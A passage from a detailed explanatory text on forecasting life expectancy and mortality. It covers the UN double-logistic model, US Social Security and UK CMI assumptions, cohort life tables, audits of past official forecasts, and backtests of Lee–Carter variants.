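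In this model, the yearly gain in life expectancy depends on how high life expectancy already is. Gains are slow at first in countries with very high mortality, then speed up as better hygiene, vaccines and basic medical care prevent childhood deaths. They slow again once chronic diseases of old age cause most deaths, because these deaths are harder to prevent and each one prevented adds fewer years.

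Two S-shaped logistic curves describe this pattern, one raising the gain and the other lowering it, which is why demographers call the model double-logistic. At a life expectancy of e, the expected gain per year is:

g(e) = k / (1 + exp(−4.4 (e − Δ1 − Δ2/2) / Δ2)) + (z − k) / (1 + exp(−4.4 (e − Δ1 − Δ2 − Δ3 − Δ4/2) / Δ4))

Here k is roughly the fastest gain, and z is the gain that continues indefinitely at high life expectancy. The four Δ values divide the rise in life expectancy into stages. The gain climbs mainly over the Δ2 years after the first Δ1, stays near its peak for Δ3 and falls over Δ4. The next table sets the four stages to 13, 41, 10 and 22, k to 0.55 and z to 0.125, which are round numbers similar in size to the UN's.

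| Female life expectancy | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain per year | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

At these rates, life expectancy takes about 20 years to rise from 50 to 60, and about 25 years to rise from 80 to 85.

The forecast is a random walk with drift, as in the Lee–Carter model, but the drift is the gain given by the curve, so it changes with the level of life expectancy. The staff estimate a separate curve for each country from its gains since 1950, leaving out the pandemic. Each country's record is short and noisy, so they use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which pulls each curve toward the worldwide pattern, most strongly where the country's data are least informative. They then simulate 10,000 paths for each country. The average path is the published projection, and the spread gives 80 and 95 percent prediction intervals.

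Male life expectancy comes from a second model, which projects the gap between the sexes and subtracts it from the female figure. The modelled gap widens while life expectancy is low, then narrows as women's life expectancy rises from about 75 to 86. Above 86, roughly the highest level observed so far, the staff hold the gap constant apart from random variation, because there is little evidence about the gap at those levels.

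The last step is to derive death rates by age from the projected e0. For 25 countries with good data, including the United States and Japan, the staff use the Lee–Carter variant with a rotating age pattern and choose each year's index so that the life table gives the projected e0. For 204 others, they lower recent death rates in the proportions typical of countries in the Human Mortality Database at the same life expectancy, until the life table matches the projection. They use standard model life tables for the remaining eight, small places such as Gibraltar.

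For most of the world's people, the projected age pattern of improvement comes from the history of a few dozen mostly rich countries. That history supports reliable estimates only up to a life expectancy of 75 to 80 years for men and 80 to 85 for women. Beyond those levels, the staff extend the patterns linearly.

The staff rely on judgment most clearly in setting z. They restrict it so that the typical long-run gain is about 1.25 years per decade. They take this pace from the highest age at which women die in countries such as Sweden and Norway, which has risen by about that much per decade since around 1970. They reason, correctly, that average lifespan cannot rise faster than maximum lifespan forever. But this only sets an upper limit on the long-run gain, because the average could rise more slowly than the maximum.

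The staff also override the model when its results look implausible. They judged the projections too high for 56 countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Türkiye, and too low for 24, including Japan, Pakistan and the Netherlands, together a third of the total. They capped the parameters that control future gains for the first group and set minimum values for the second, using the leading countries in each region as a guide. Japan's long-run gain in life expectancy, for example, cannot fall below 0.0885 years per calendar year.

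The UN Population Division says these changes are needed because a country with a recent, rapid fall in child mortality could otherwise overtake today's leaders by 2100, while one that stagnated for a few decades would lag too far behind. Both outcomes seem unlikely. But the changes mean that the convergence between countries comes partly from the analysts' judgment rather than the data, much as it did when Lee added three Eastern European populations to a low-mortality group. They also make the method harder to test, because a researcher who runs the formula on old data leaves out the corrections that UN staff would have made at the time.

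The staff add assumptions about the HIV epidemic for 60 countries where the share of adult men or women with HIV has at some time reached at least 1 percent. They expect the share of adults with HIV to fall to about a tenth of its 2023 level by 2100, and treatment coverage to reach at least 90 percent by 2050.

### US Social Security: rates of decline by cause

The US Social Security actuaries project death rates directly. They divide deaths into five age groups and six causes, and the program's trustees assume a long-run rate of decline for each of the 30 combinations. These rates apply in full from 2050. *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) compares the assumed rates with past ones. The figures below are for men aged 65 to 84, and a negative number means the death rate rose.

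| Cause of death | Yearly decline 1979–2024, % | Yearly decline 2014–2024, % | Assumed from 2050, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 2.52 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
| Cancer | 1.13 | 2.04 | 0.9 |
| Violence and accidents | 0.04 | −2.11 | 0.5 |
| Respiratory disease | 0.71 | 2.18 | 0.3 |
| Dementia | −6.01 | −0.58 | 0.1 |
| Other | −0.42 | −1.15 | 0.3 |
| All causes | 1.27 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

All the assumed rates depart from past trends. For cardiovascular disease, the trustees assumed a decline slower than the long-run one but faster than the recent one. For dementia, they assumed a very slight fall, although the past trend was a steep rise. They applied the same assumptions to women, whose past rates were different.

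To project death rates before 2050, the actuaries fit a straight line to the logarithm of the death rates from 2009 to 2019 and 2024 for each age group, sex and cause of death. The slope gives the starting rate of decline. Where a death rate has been rising, they carry forward only three-quarters of the rise. Like Lee and Carter, they start from fitted death rates instead of observed ones. The rates of decline then move to their long-run values by 2050.

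When forecasters project mortality separately for each cause of death, the decline in total mortality tends to slow over time, even if the death rate from each cause falls by a constant percentage. Suppose that cardiovascular disease and dementia each kill 1,000 people per 100,000 a year, and that their death rates fall by 1.9 and 0.1 percent annually. Total mortality at first falls by 1.0 percent a year. After 50 years the two rates are 383 and 951, so dementia causes most of the deaths and the total falls by only 0.6 percent a year. Extrapolating the total would miss this slowdown. But the forecast by cause depends on the assumption that medicine will make little progress against dementia for half a century.

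Under the trustees' assumptions, the death rate for all ages and causes together falls by an average of 0.71 percent a year from 2050 to 2100, compared with 1.00 percent from 1900 to 2024. The trustees also publish a "low-cost" alternative, in which the long-run rates of decline are a third as large, so people die sooner and collect less in pensions, and a "high-cost" alternative, in which the rates are twice as large. The age-adjusted death rate, which was 776 per 100,000 people in 2024, falls to 447 by 2100 in the main projection, 640 in the low-cost alternative and 296 in the high-cost one. The trustees don't state a probability for either alternative, so researchers cannot score their coverage as they can for the UN's intervals.

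The actuaries defend their use of judgment by arguing that extrapolation makes sense only if future conditions will resemble past ones. Antibiotics, clean water and wider access to medical care produced much of the twentieth-century decline in mortality, and the actuaries expect each to contribute much less in future. They also expect obesity to slow progress. Listing an assumption for every cause of death also lets critics compare each one with the historical record.

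The actuaries also interpret the evidence on maximum lifespan differently from the UN staff. They note that the oldest verified age, 122, shows no sign of rising much, and they expect biological limits to slow future gains in life expectancy, whereas the UN staff allow steady gains to continue indefinitely. The observations behind these forecasts are compatible, because the oldest deaths in Sweden or Norway can occur at later ages for decades without reaching the world record.

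Medical specialists partly agree with the actuaries. In a 2016 study, researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked specialists to predict how fast death rates from each cause would fall through 2040. For people aged 85 and over, they expected declines close to the trustees' assumptions for cancer and respiratory disease. For cardiovascular disease, they expected declines of 0.5 percent a year for women and 0.6 percent for men, while the trustees assume 1.5 percent in the long run. The projections cover different periods, but the gap is large for such a common cause of death.

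Most outside advisers have said that the trustees expect too little improvement in mortality. Technical panels appointed by the program's advisory board in 2015 and 2019 both recommended assuming a long-run decline in death rates of about 1 percent a year. The 2019 panel accepted projections by cause of death for about 20 years but advised against them over longer periods. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calls the latest mortality assumptions unpersuasive and argues that they help mask the program's worsening finances. The Social Security Administration now projects a death rate for 2050 about 2 percent higher than it did a year earlier, which improves the program's projected balance. The rate rose mainly because of new data and the decision to include 2024 in the trend.

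The trustees' assumptions give a US life expectancy of 81.7 years in 2056, compared with 82.3 in the Congressional Budget Office's projection and 83.8 in the Census Bureau's. After 2028, the Budget Office continues the average decline in death rates from 1950 to 2019 for each age group. This method is close to a simple baseline, and the trustees' detailed assumptions by cause of death give a result only 0.6 year lower. Lee's 2016 extrapolation also gave about the same 75-year program balance as the trustees' death rates from the year before. The trustees' caution therefore has a smaller effect than the debate over methods might suggest, at least over these horizons.

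### The UK model: recent improvement and an assumed long-term rate

British pension funds and insurers often start from a model by the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a company owned by the UK actuaries' professional body. The latest version, CMI_2025, uses data for England and Wales from 1985 to 2025. The model projects mortality improvements, which are the percentage falls in death rates from one year to the next. If the death rate at age 85 falls from 10 percent to 9.8 percent, the improvement is 2 percent. An actuary applies these improvements to a table of current death rates for a specific group, such as the members of a pension scheme.

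The model first smooths the historical data to estimate how quickly mortality is now improving at each age. It separates trends by age and calendar year from trends that follow a generation as it ages. The previous version, CMI_2024, introduced five terms for trends over calendar time, and the latest version keeps both these terms and an adjustment for the pandemic. Earlier versions had only one such term, which cannot represent very different trends at different ages. In 2025, mortality at ages 60 to 79 was 7 percent below its 2015–2019 average, but at ages 20 to 59 it was 2 percent above.

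The current improvements then move gradually to a long-term rate that the user chooses. The CMI does not recommend a rate, but it uses 1.5 percent a year in its own illustrations because many users do.

A simplified example shows the effect of the long-term rate. Suppose mortality is now improving by 0.5 percent a year and the rate of improvement moves to its long-term value in equal steps over 20 years. With a long-term rate of 1.5 percent, death rates fall to 81 percent of their starting level after 20 years and 52 percent after 50. With a long-term rate of 1 percent, they fall to 86 and 63 percent. The difference is modest at first, but after 50 years death rates are more than a fifth higher in the second forecast.

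The CMI's illustrative rate is also more than twice the 0.63 percent a year that the US trustees' assumptions imply for people aged 65 and over from 2050 to 2100. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because pension scheme members tend to live in less deprived areas, where mortality at ages 65 to 89 improved about 1.5 percent a year faster than in more deprived areas between 2001 and 2020. But if a gap that wide between Britain and the United States lasted indefinitely, the two populations would become very different, so the two assumptions are unlikely to both be good forecasts for their whole populations.

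The CMI describes its model as a framework for assumptions that doesn't give a single answer, and it calls its recent choices to leave parts of the method unchanged "subjective decisions". Leaving the long-term rate to users makes sense, since they know their own members and bear the cost of errors. Users set the rate, so nobody can score the model's long-range accuracy without first choosing one.

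Projections also depend on how quickly mortality improvements blend into the long-term rate. LCP, a consultancy, objected that in CMI_2024 the improvements at ages 90 to 100 return to that rate almost immediately, although mortality at those ages had barely improved between 2010 and 2019. It suggested a slower return, which would keep projected death rates higher for longer, but the method has not changed since.

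New data can also change the projections. According to the Continuous Mortality Investigation's *CMI Model shows further rise in cohort life expectancy* (2026), low mortality in 2025 raised cohort life expectancy at age 65 by about eight weeks for men and six for women compared with the previous version of the model. Most new versions since 2015 have lowered life expectancy, typically because actuaries projected slower improvement in mortality, not because mortality was rising.

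### Completing a cohort table

A pension fund needs cohort life expectancy at 65 because it is an estimate of how long the fund's new pensioners will collect payments. Most of the death rates needed to calculate it are for future years. Demographers use a grid with one row for each age and one column for each year. They enter observed death rates for past years and projected ones for future years, then read along the diagonal. For someone aged 70 in 2026, they use the projected rate for age 71 in 2027, for age 72 in 2028, and so on to the last age in the table.

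The next example uses ten-year steps to keep the grid small. It follows 1,000 people in an imaginary population who turn 60 at the start of 2006. The values on their diagonal are in bold. The first three rows give the chance of dying within the ten years, and the last gives the average years lived after 90.

| Age | 2006–2015, observed | 2016–2025, observed | 2026–2035, projected | From 2036, projected |
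|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | **12%** | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| 70–79 | 30% | **25%** | 22% | 20% |
| 80–89 | 65% | 62% | **60%** | 55% |
| 90 and over | 3.5 years | 3.6 years | 3.8 years | **4.0 years** |

Of the 1,000 people, 880 reach 70 and 660 reach 80. Under the projection, 264 reach 90 and live another four years on average. If deaths occur midway through each interval on average, the group lives 9,400 person-years in its sixties, 7,700 in its seventies, 4,620 in its eighties and 1,056 after 90. The total of 22,776 gives a cohort life expectancy of 22.8 years at age 60. The period table for 2006–2015, which uses only the first column, gives 21.8.

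By the end of 2025, this cohort had lived three-quarters of those person-years, so the forecast has a limited effect on the result. If mortality after 80 stayed at its 2016–2025 level, the estimate would fall only from 22.8 to 22.6 years. For people who turn 60 in 2026, every value on the diagonal is a projection. The Continuous Mortality Investigation therefore describes period life expectancy as objective and cohort life expectancy as subjective.

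### Slower gains for generations born after 1938

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, completed cohort tables on a much larger scale to test whether the rapid gains of the early twentieth century would continue for people who are still alive. They used data from 23 high-income countries and six forecasting methods, some established and some recent. According to INED, Camarda's institute, some of the methods work on cohorts directly instead of projecting period rates. One is a linear version of the Lee–Carter model, and another forecasts how the distribution of ages at death changes between generations.

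For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy rose by about 0.46 year with each successive birth cohort. For those born from 1939 to 2000, all six forecasting methods gave slower gains. The slowdown ranged from 37 to 52 percent, according to ADA News' *Life expectancy gains may be slowing for current generations*, which leaves gains of 0.22 to 0.29 year per cohort. At those rates, life expectancy for the 2000 cohort is 11 to 15 years lower than if the earlier pace had continued. In these forecasts, no generation born after 1939 reaches an average of 100 years.

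The main cause is slower improvement at very young ages, especially under 5. Early in the twentieth century, many children died, and preventing a child's death added decades of life. Far fewer children die now, so little room remains for such gains. Preventing every infant death in the 2024 US life table would raise life expectancy by about 0.44 year. That one-time gain is slightly less than the average gain from one birth cohort to the next between 1900 and 1938.

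This part of the slowdown has already been observed, because everyone born by 2000 has passed through childhood and their mortality at young ages is on record. Forecasts are needed for the rest of their lives, and mortality at older ages would have to fall much faster to make up the difference. Andrade and colleagues tested this possibility by assuming that survival among adults and older people improved at twice the forecast rate. The gains in life expectancy still fell short of the earlier pace, according to the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly*.

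The test is stronger evidence for the result than the agreement among the six methods. Those methods use much the same historical data, so they could all be wrong in the same direction if old-age mortality breaks from its past trend. Doubling the rate of improvement covers a large break of this kind, but a treatment that slowed aging itself could reduce mortality by more than the test allows.

None of these forecasts can yet be checked against completed cohorts. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2025), where Andrade works, calls them "educated estimates" that apply to populations, not individuals. People born in 1939 turned 87 in 2026, so their cohort life expectancy will be nearly certain within about 20 years, but for people born in 2000 it will remain partly a forecast until the next century.

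## How published forecasts turned out

Forecasts for the generation born in 2000 can't be scored for decades, but many older forecasts of period life expectancy have reached their target years. An audit compares these published forecasts with the outcomes. Unlike a backtest, it tests the forecaster's judgment as well as the model, and nobody can use hindsight to improve the result. For most of the twentieth century, forecasters underestimated life expectancy.

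### Ceilings on life expectancy

In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach, given the knowledge of the time. His estimates implied a life expectancy of 64.75 years for both sexes, when the US figure was about 57. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where life expectancy for non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921 (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002, *Broken limits to life expectancy*).

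Later predicted limits on life expectancy also proved too low. In 1990 the demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years unless science found a way to slow aging. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996 without any such breakthrough. Oeppen and Vaupel calculated that the limits experts published from 1928 to 1990 were exceeded on average five years after publication.

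Official forecasters built these limits into their projections. In 1973 the United Nations assumed that life expectancy would never exceed 72.6 years for men or 77.5 for women in any country, according to a paper on low fertility quoted by the economics website Econlib (2009). In 2024 life expectancy in the United States was 3.9 years above both limits, though still far below the world's highest. Several national agencies also used ceilings into the 1990s. Keilman (2018), in *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy*, lists a Norwegian forecast from 1990 and a Dutch one from 1995 that held mortality constant after 2010, and a Danish one from 1997 that held it constant after 2012.

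At least one proposed limit on life expectancy has lasted longer. According to Waldron's *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* (2005), Olshansky and Bruce Carnes estimated in 2001 that average life expectancy for women could reach at most 88.0 years. Fifteen years later, the Japanese record for women was just over 87.

Oeppen and Vaupel proposed forecasting life expectancy from a trend instead of assuming a ceiling. They used the highest national life expectancy for women in each year, which demographers call best-practice life expectancy. It rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000, or about 2.5 years per decade. A straight line accounts for 99 percent of the variation in this record. The record for men rose almost as steadily, by about 2.2 years per decade.

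"Broken Limits to Life Expectancy" (2002) forecast a country's life expectancy by extending the linear trend in the record, the highest national life expectancy in each year, and subtracting the country's gap from it. The record is steadier than any single country's history because another country can take the lead when the current leader slows down. American women trailed the record by ten years in 1900, by less than one in 1950 and by about five in 2000. Allowing for a gap of one to ten years gave them a life expectancy between 92.5 and 101.5 years in 2070, a range too wide for most planning. The Social Security forecast of 1999 was 83.9 years.

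Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020), in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, write that the linear rise in record life expectancy has continued to the present. Their figures fit that claim only loosely. The record rose from almost 85 years in 2000 to just over 87 in 2016, a gain of two to three years, whereas the linear trend predicted 3.9.

### European statistical agencies

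*Empirical errors and predicted errors in fertility, mortality and migration forecasts* (Keilman and Pham, 2004) compares forecasts published since 1950 by the national statistical agencies of 14 European countries with outcomes up to 2000. On average, forecasts of life expectancy were 1.0 to 1.3 years too low after 10 years and 3.2 to 3.4 years too low after 20.

Forecasts made 10 years ahead had a mean absolute error of 1.3 years, hardly larger than the bias, so most of the errors must have had the same sign. Keilman and Pham estimate a 20 percent chance that a 10-year forecast for women would be wrong by at least 1.9 years. They included the high and low variants that agencies published alongside their main forecasts, because few agencies said which variant they thought most likely. Including these variants probably increased the spread of the errors more than the bias.

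Keilman puts the rise in period life expectancy in developed countries at one to two years per decade, so a forecast of no change would have been two to four years too low after 20 years. The agencies' error at that horizon was 3.3 years. The countries and periods do not match exactly, but this rough comparison suggests that the agencies did little better than if they had assumed life expectancy would stay constant.

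Some forecasts proved too low long before their target year. In 1993 Statistics Norway forecast a male life expectancy of about 79 years in 2050. Male life expectancy had reached 81 by 2018, when the agency raised its forecast for 2050 to 87. Japan's official forecast of 1997 was 82.95 years in 2050 for the two sexes combined, and life expectancy there had reached 82.7 by about 2008.

Keilman attributes the bias mainly to forecasters' reliance on recent data. Life expectancy rose slowly in the 1950s and early 1960s, especially for men, and fell in some countries, so forecasters concluded that it was close to its maximum. Deaths from cardiovascular disease then declined steeply, which nobody had projected, and the agencies raised their forecasts only gradually. In six countries, official forecasts of male life expectancy in 2000 rose from 70–72 years when made in the early 1970s to about 76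 when made in the late 1990s. In 1978, the political scientist William Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for this habit of giving too much weight to recent data and too little to the long-term trend.

Official forecasts for most of the fourteen countries missed the same decline in heart disease, so the countries are not fourteen independent cases. The sizes of the errors did not always rise and fall together. For five-year forecasts of male life expectancy, Keilman and Pham found a correlation of 0.94 between Sweden and the United Kingdom and −0.71 between Denmark and the Netherlands, though some countries contributed only a handful of forecasts. On average, however, the errors were in the same direction across the group. The audit is therefore strong evidence that agencies missed one large change in mortality, but much weaker evidence that official forecasts always run low.

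United Nations projections have a similar record. Lee cites a US National Academy of Sciences study of projections the UN made before 2005. After 25 years, projected life expectancy was on average 4.5 years too low for the United States, Australia and Japan, and 2 years too low for Europe and the former Soviet Union. The smaller figure does not necessarily reflect better forecasting, because mortality trends changed abruptly in the Soviet countries, and forecasts that were too high there probably offset some that were too low elsewhere.

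Forecasters do not appear to have learned quickly from these errors. *A new method of projecting populations* cites Keilman's 2008 conclusion that demographic forecasts in the 14 countries had not become more accurate in 25 years, and a similar finding from Shaw's 2007 review of UK projections. Both findings concern population forecasts as a whole, which also depend on births and migration. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which monitors the UK's public finances, reviews the British record in *The evolution of population projections since 1955*. Its response is to base its long-term projections on several population variants instead of one.

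Most of the agencies that had used ceilings on life expectancy dropped them during the 1990s and began to project continued gains. The average error of forecasts from the 1970s reflects methods these agencies no longer use, so adding it to a current forecast as a correction would be risky.

Extending Statistics Norway's run of upward revisions gave a male life expectancy of 97 years in 2050, and in 2018 Keilman thought the outcome would probably be closer to 97 than to the official forecast of 87. For life expectancy to pass 92, the midpoint, Norwegian men would have to gain more than 11 years in 32 years, or about 0.34 years annually. This seems very unlikely, because the world record for men had risen by only 0.22 years annually.

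### US Social Security

The trustees of the US Social Security program have repeatedly published forecasts for the same target years, so readers can follow their errors from one report to the next. Waldron compares forecasts for 2000 with the outcome. The table gives the errors in years, forecast minus outcome, for selected reports.

| Forecast published | Years ahead | Men, at birth | Women, at birth | Men, at 65 | Women, at 65 |
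|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 48 | −2.6 | −3.9 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| 1966 | 34 | −3.7 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| 1974 | 26 | −5.0 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| 1980 | 20 | −1.2 | +1.8 | −0.3 | +2.3 |
| 1990 | 10 | −1.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 1995 | 5 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

The 1974 forecast for men was almost twice as far off as the 1952 forecast, although it looked only about half as far ahead. In 1988, Olshansky attributed this to the periods from which forecasters extrapolated. In the 1970s, they assumed that the slow progress of the 1950s and 1960s would continue, so their forecasts were too low. Their forecasts from the early 1980s were too high, particularly for women, because they extended the rapid progress of the 1970s.

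Olshansky blamed extrapolation itself. The demographer John Wilmoth, looking at the same history, blamed forecasters for reacting to short-term fluctuations and recommended fitting longer periods. The US errors fit both explanations. A forecaster who extends the trend of the last decade will miss every change in direction, and using the last half-century instead prevents only the errors caused by temporary changes.

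The 1980 forecast also shows how combining the sexes can hide errors. Its errors of −1.2 and +1.8 years average only +0.3, which would look excellent for a 20-year forecast. The error at age 65 matters more for a pension program than the error at birth, and for women it was +2.3 years.

Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, extended the audit to 2010. Every report from 1982 to 2005 underestimated male life expectancy in 2005, and every report from 1982 to 2010 underestimated it in 2010. Forecasts for women were too high in the 1980s but, like those for men, too low after 2000.

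Some of these errors were large even at short horizons. In 2005 the trustees forecast that men aged 65 in 2010 would live another 16.6 years on average, but the figure turned out to be 17.9. Kashin and colleagues calculate that death rates above age 65 would have had to be almost 19 percent higher for the forecast to be right. With rates that high, the program would have had about 151,000 fewer men to pay.

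Kashin and colleagues considered whether the recession of 2007 to 2009 caused the trustees' errors, because death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises. Earlier studies implied that the recession lowered death rates by about 2.3 percent. The errors in the 2010 report corresponded to reductions of 5.2 percent for men and 7.6 percent for women, so the recession could explain less than half of either error. The trustees had also been underestimating life expectancy for several years before the recession began.

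The trustees' low-cost and high-cost alternatives were no better at covering the outcome. Of the 29 ranges they published for male life expectancy at 65 in 2010, only one contained the true value. The trustees attach no probability to these ranges, but this coverage is still poor, because recent reports describe program costs outside them as unlikely.

The 29 failures are related, because all the ranges were for the same number and the actuaries who prepared each report started from much the same data and assumptions as the year before. Kashin and colleagues have shown that one error persisted for almost three decades without an adequate correction. This is a serious criticism of how the agency updated its forecasts, but it is weaker evidence of how often a new range will fail.

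### The original Lee–Carter forecast

Lee and Carter's 1992 forecast of US life expectancy is an unusually clean test of extrapolation because they published it and did not revise it. Lee compared it with the outcome after 25 years. The forecast gain between 1989 and 2014 was 3.96 years, and the actual gain was 3.90. The half-year error at the start remained, but the error in the trend was almost zero. Over similar horizons, the European agencies' forecasts were off by more than three years.

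Lee attributes some of this success to luck, which is fair for one forecast of one country. The choice of end year also helped. In Bye and colleagues' series, US life expectancy rose by only 0.2 year between 2015 and 2019, whereas it would have risen by 0.6 year at the average pace of the Lee–Carter forecast. A 30-year check would therefore have found that the forecast gain exceeded the actual gain, even before the pandemic.

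### The error changes sign

Around 2010, gains in life expectancy slowed in several rich countries, including Britain and the United States. By then, most forecasters had stopped assuming a ceiling on life expectancy and were extending the rapid gains of the previous decades, so their forecasts were too high. Assumption drag, the continued use of outdated assumptions, caused both this error and the earlier underestimates.

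In 2012 Britain's Office for National Statistics expected life expectancy to rise by 0.18 years annually until 2047, according to the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. It later lowered this to 0.12 years annually for 2022 to 2047. Over 35 years, the first rate would add 6.3 years and the second 4.2. The Social Market Foundation considers even the lower rate far above the recent rate. The Continuous Mortality Investigation has also lowered its projections in most versions of its model since 2015.

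The reasons for the slowdown differ between countries. Vaupel and colleagues attribute the US stagnation to rising mortality below age 65, including deaths from opioids. Progress at older ages also slowed. In the trustees' figures, cardiovascular mortality among men aged 65 to 84 fell less than a third as fast from 2014 to 2024 as over the full period since 1979.

The slowdown also changes how accurate some older US forecasts look. In 2004 the Social Security trustees forecast a life expectancy of 79.5 years in 2030. In 2002 the researcher Kevin White extended the linear trend of leading countries and got 83.3. US life expectancy in 2024 was 79.0 years. It would have to rise by another half a year by 2030 to match the trustees' forecast, and by 4.3 years to match White's.

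The trustees may thus turn out to be nearly right with the kind of forecast that Kashin and colleagues found much too pessimistic. The trustees underestimated the gains before 2010 and did not foresee the stagnation afterward, and these errors partly canceled, so a nearly correct forecast would not vindicate their method. Kashin and colleagues were correct about the years they studied, but their data ended just as the trend was changing.

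A forecast published in *The Lancet* in 2017 now seems likely to miss in the opposite direction, by being too high. Vasilis Kontis and colleagues combined 21 models to project life expectancy in 35 industrialized countries in 2030. For the United States they projected 79.5 years for men and 83.3 for women. In 2024 life expectancy there was 76.5 for men and 81.4 for women, so men would have to gain half a year annually to reach the projection, about twice the pace of the best-practice trend. Kontis and colleagues also estimated a 57 percent chance that life expectancy for South Korean women would pass 90 years by 2030. It was 86.6 in 2024, so it would have to rise by more than three years in six.

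The pandemic explains part of these shortfalls, but the US stagnation began before it. Combining models protects a forecast against errors specific to any one of them, but it helps much less when all 21 are fitted to the same decades of steady gains in life expectancy and those gains then slow.

### Will the long trend continue?

Demographers disagree about whether the slowdown is a pause or a lasting change. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy slowed overall from 1990 to 2019 in ten populations, including those of Japan, France, South Korea and the United States. They consider it unlikely that more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men will survive to 100 unless medicine can slow aging itself.

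Vaupel and colleagues assume that life expectancy will keep rising by two years per decade. Half of the children born in 2000 would then live to at least 101 in France, 103 in Japan and 97 in the United States. They acknowledge considerable uncertainty and say that most experts expect something between this pace and a slower one.

The disagreement is mainly about death rates at old ages, because gains among the young can no longer add much to life expectancy. HealthDay's *Pace of improvement in life expectancy has declined* reports that mortality trends under age 5 account for more than half of the slowdown that Andrade and colleagues found between generations, and trends under age 20 for more than two-thirds.

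Without further gains from lower mortality at young ages, adult death rates must now fall by about 2.4 percent every year to keep best-practice life expectancy rising at its old pace of about a quarter of a year annually. Adult death rates rise by roughly 10 percent with each year of age, so if they fall by about 2.4 percent at all adult ages, people face each level of risk a quarter of a year later, which adds about that much to life expectancy. According to Vaupel and colleagues, the risk of death for Swedish women aged 85 fell from about 17 percent in 1950 to 7 percent in 2018, an average decline of only 1.3 percent a year.

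Vaupel and colleagues have good evidence that old-age mortality can fall for a long time. A French woman aged 70 in 2016 had the same risk of death as one aged 59 in 1966. The excess mortality of older East Germans disappeared quickly after reunification, so better conditions can help even people who are already very old. They also point out that record life expectancy kept rising even as the source of most of the gains shifted from the young before 1950 to older people in recent decades.

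But the same data show less progress at the oldest ages, on which life expectancy increasingly depends as more people survive to their nineties. Between 1966 and 2016, the age at which women in France, Japan, Sweden and the United States faced a given risk of death rose by 7 to 15 years at age 70 but only 5 to 10 years at age 90. In Sweden, mortality above 95 did not improve.

The competing forecasts are a little closer than they look, because some predict the average length of life and others predict the age that half of a generation will reach. The average is usually lower because early deaths pull it down. Andrade and colleagues' finding that no generation born by 2000 will average 100 years is therefore compatible with half of such a generation reaching 100 in a few places. Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, expect this, but probably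 only in the regions where people live longest.

Present evidence favors the view of Olshansky and colleagues that gains in life expectancy are slowing. The failure of the ceilings proposed in 1928 and 1990 does not count much against this view, because life expectancy can keep rising for a century while the yearly gains shrink. Japanese women had a life expectancy of 87.1 years in 2024, almost the same as in 2016, whereas the best-practice trend would have added nearly two years over that period. The pandemic interrupted those years, so the next decade of Japanese data will be a fairer test.

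## Tests of demographic models on past data

Audits are limited to published forecasts, and most newer methods are too recent to have many. Backtests avoid this problem. A researcher can fit a model only to data up to 1985, for example, and immediately score its forecasts for 1986 to 2000.

A backtest also gives every method the same countries, years and data, so differences in accuracy come from the methods themselves. In an audit, they may come from the forecasters' judgment or the year they published. But hindsight can affect a backtest. Lee and Miller designed their variant in 2001, after seeing how the original Lee–Carter model had missed US mortality in the 1990s, so a test of the variant on those years is not fully blind, even if the researcher fits it only to earlier data.

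With a single jump-off year, the results depend on one stretch of history. Many researchers therefore use a rolling design, in which they move the jump-off year forward, refit the model and forecast again. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a working paper from the US Social Security Administration, used this design for 16 industrialized countries. Its US data end in 2002, and the first year it forecasts is 1980. That gives 23 forecasts one year ahead, 22 two years ahead, and so on down to one forecast 23 years ahead, for a total of 276. Forecasts from neighboring jump-off years use nearly the same data and cover nearly the same years, so they provide much less evidence than 276 independent forecasts would.

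### Five methods, one jump-off year

Booth and colleagues (2006) fitted five methods to data up to 1985 for men and women in ten countries, and forecast death rates for 1986 to 2000. Four were the original Lee–Carter model and its Lee–Miller, Booth–Maindonald–Smith and Hyndman–Ullah versions. The fifth, by De Jong and Tickle, makes the Lee–Carter model's multipliers vary smoothly with age. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

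| Method | Log death rates, men | Log death rates, women | e0, men (years) | e0, women (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Lee–Miller | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Booth–Maindonald–Smith | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| De Jong–Tickle | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

All four later methods forecast death rates clearly more accurately than the original Lee–Carter method, and they did not differ significantly from one another. For both sexes combined, the mean absolute error in the log death rate was 0.384 for Lee–Carter and 0.149 for Hyndman–Ullah. An error of 0.384 means a forecast death rate 47 percent too high or 32 percent too low, while 0.149 means one 16 percent too high or 14 percent too low.

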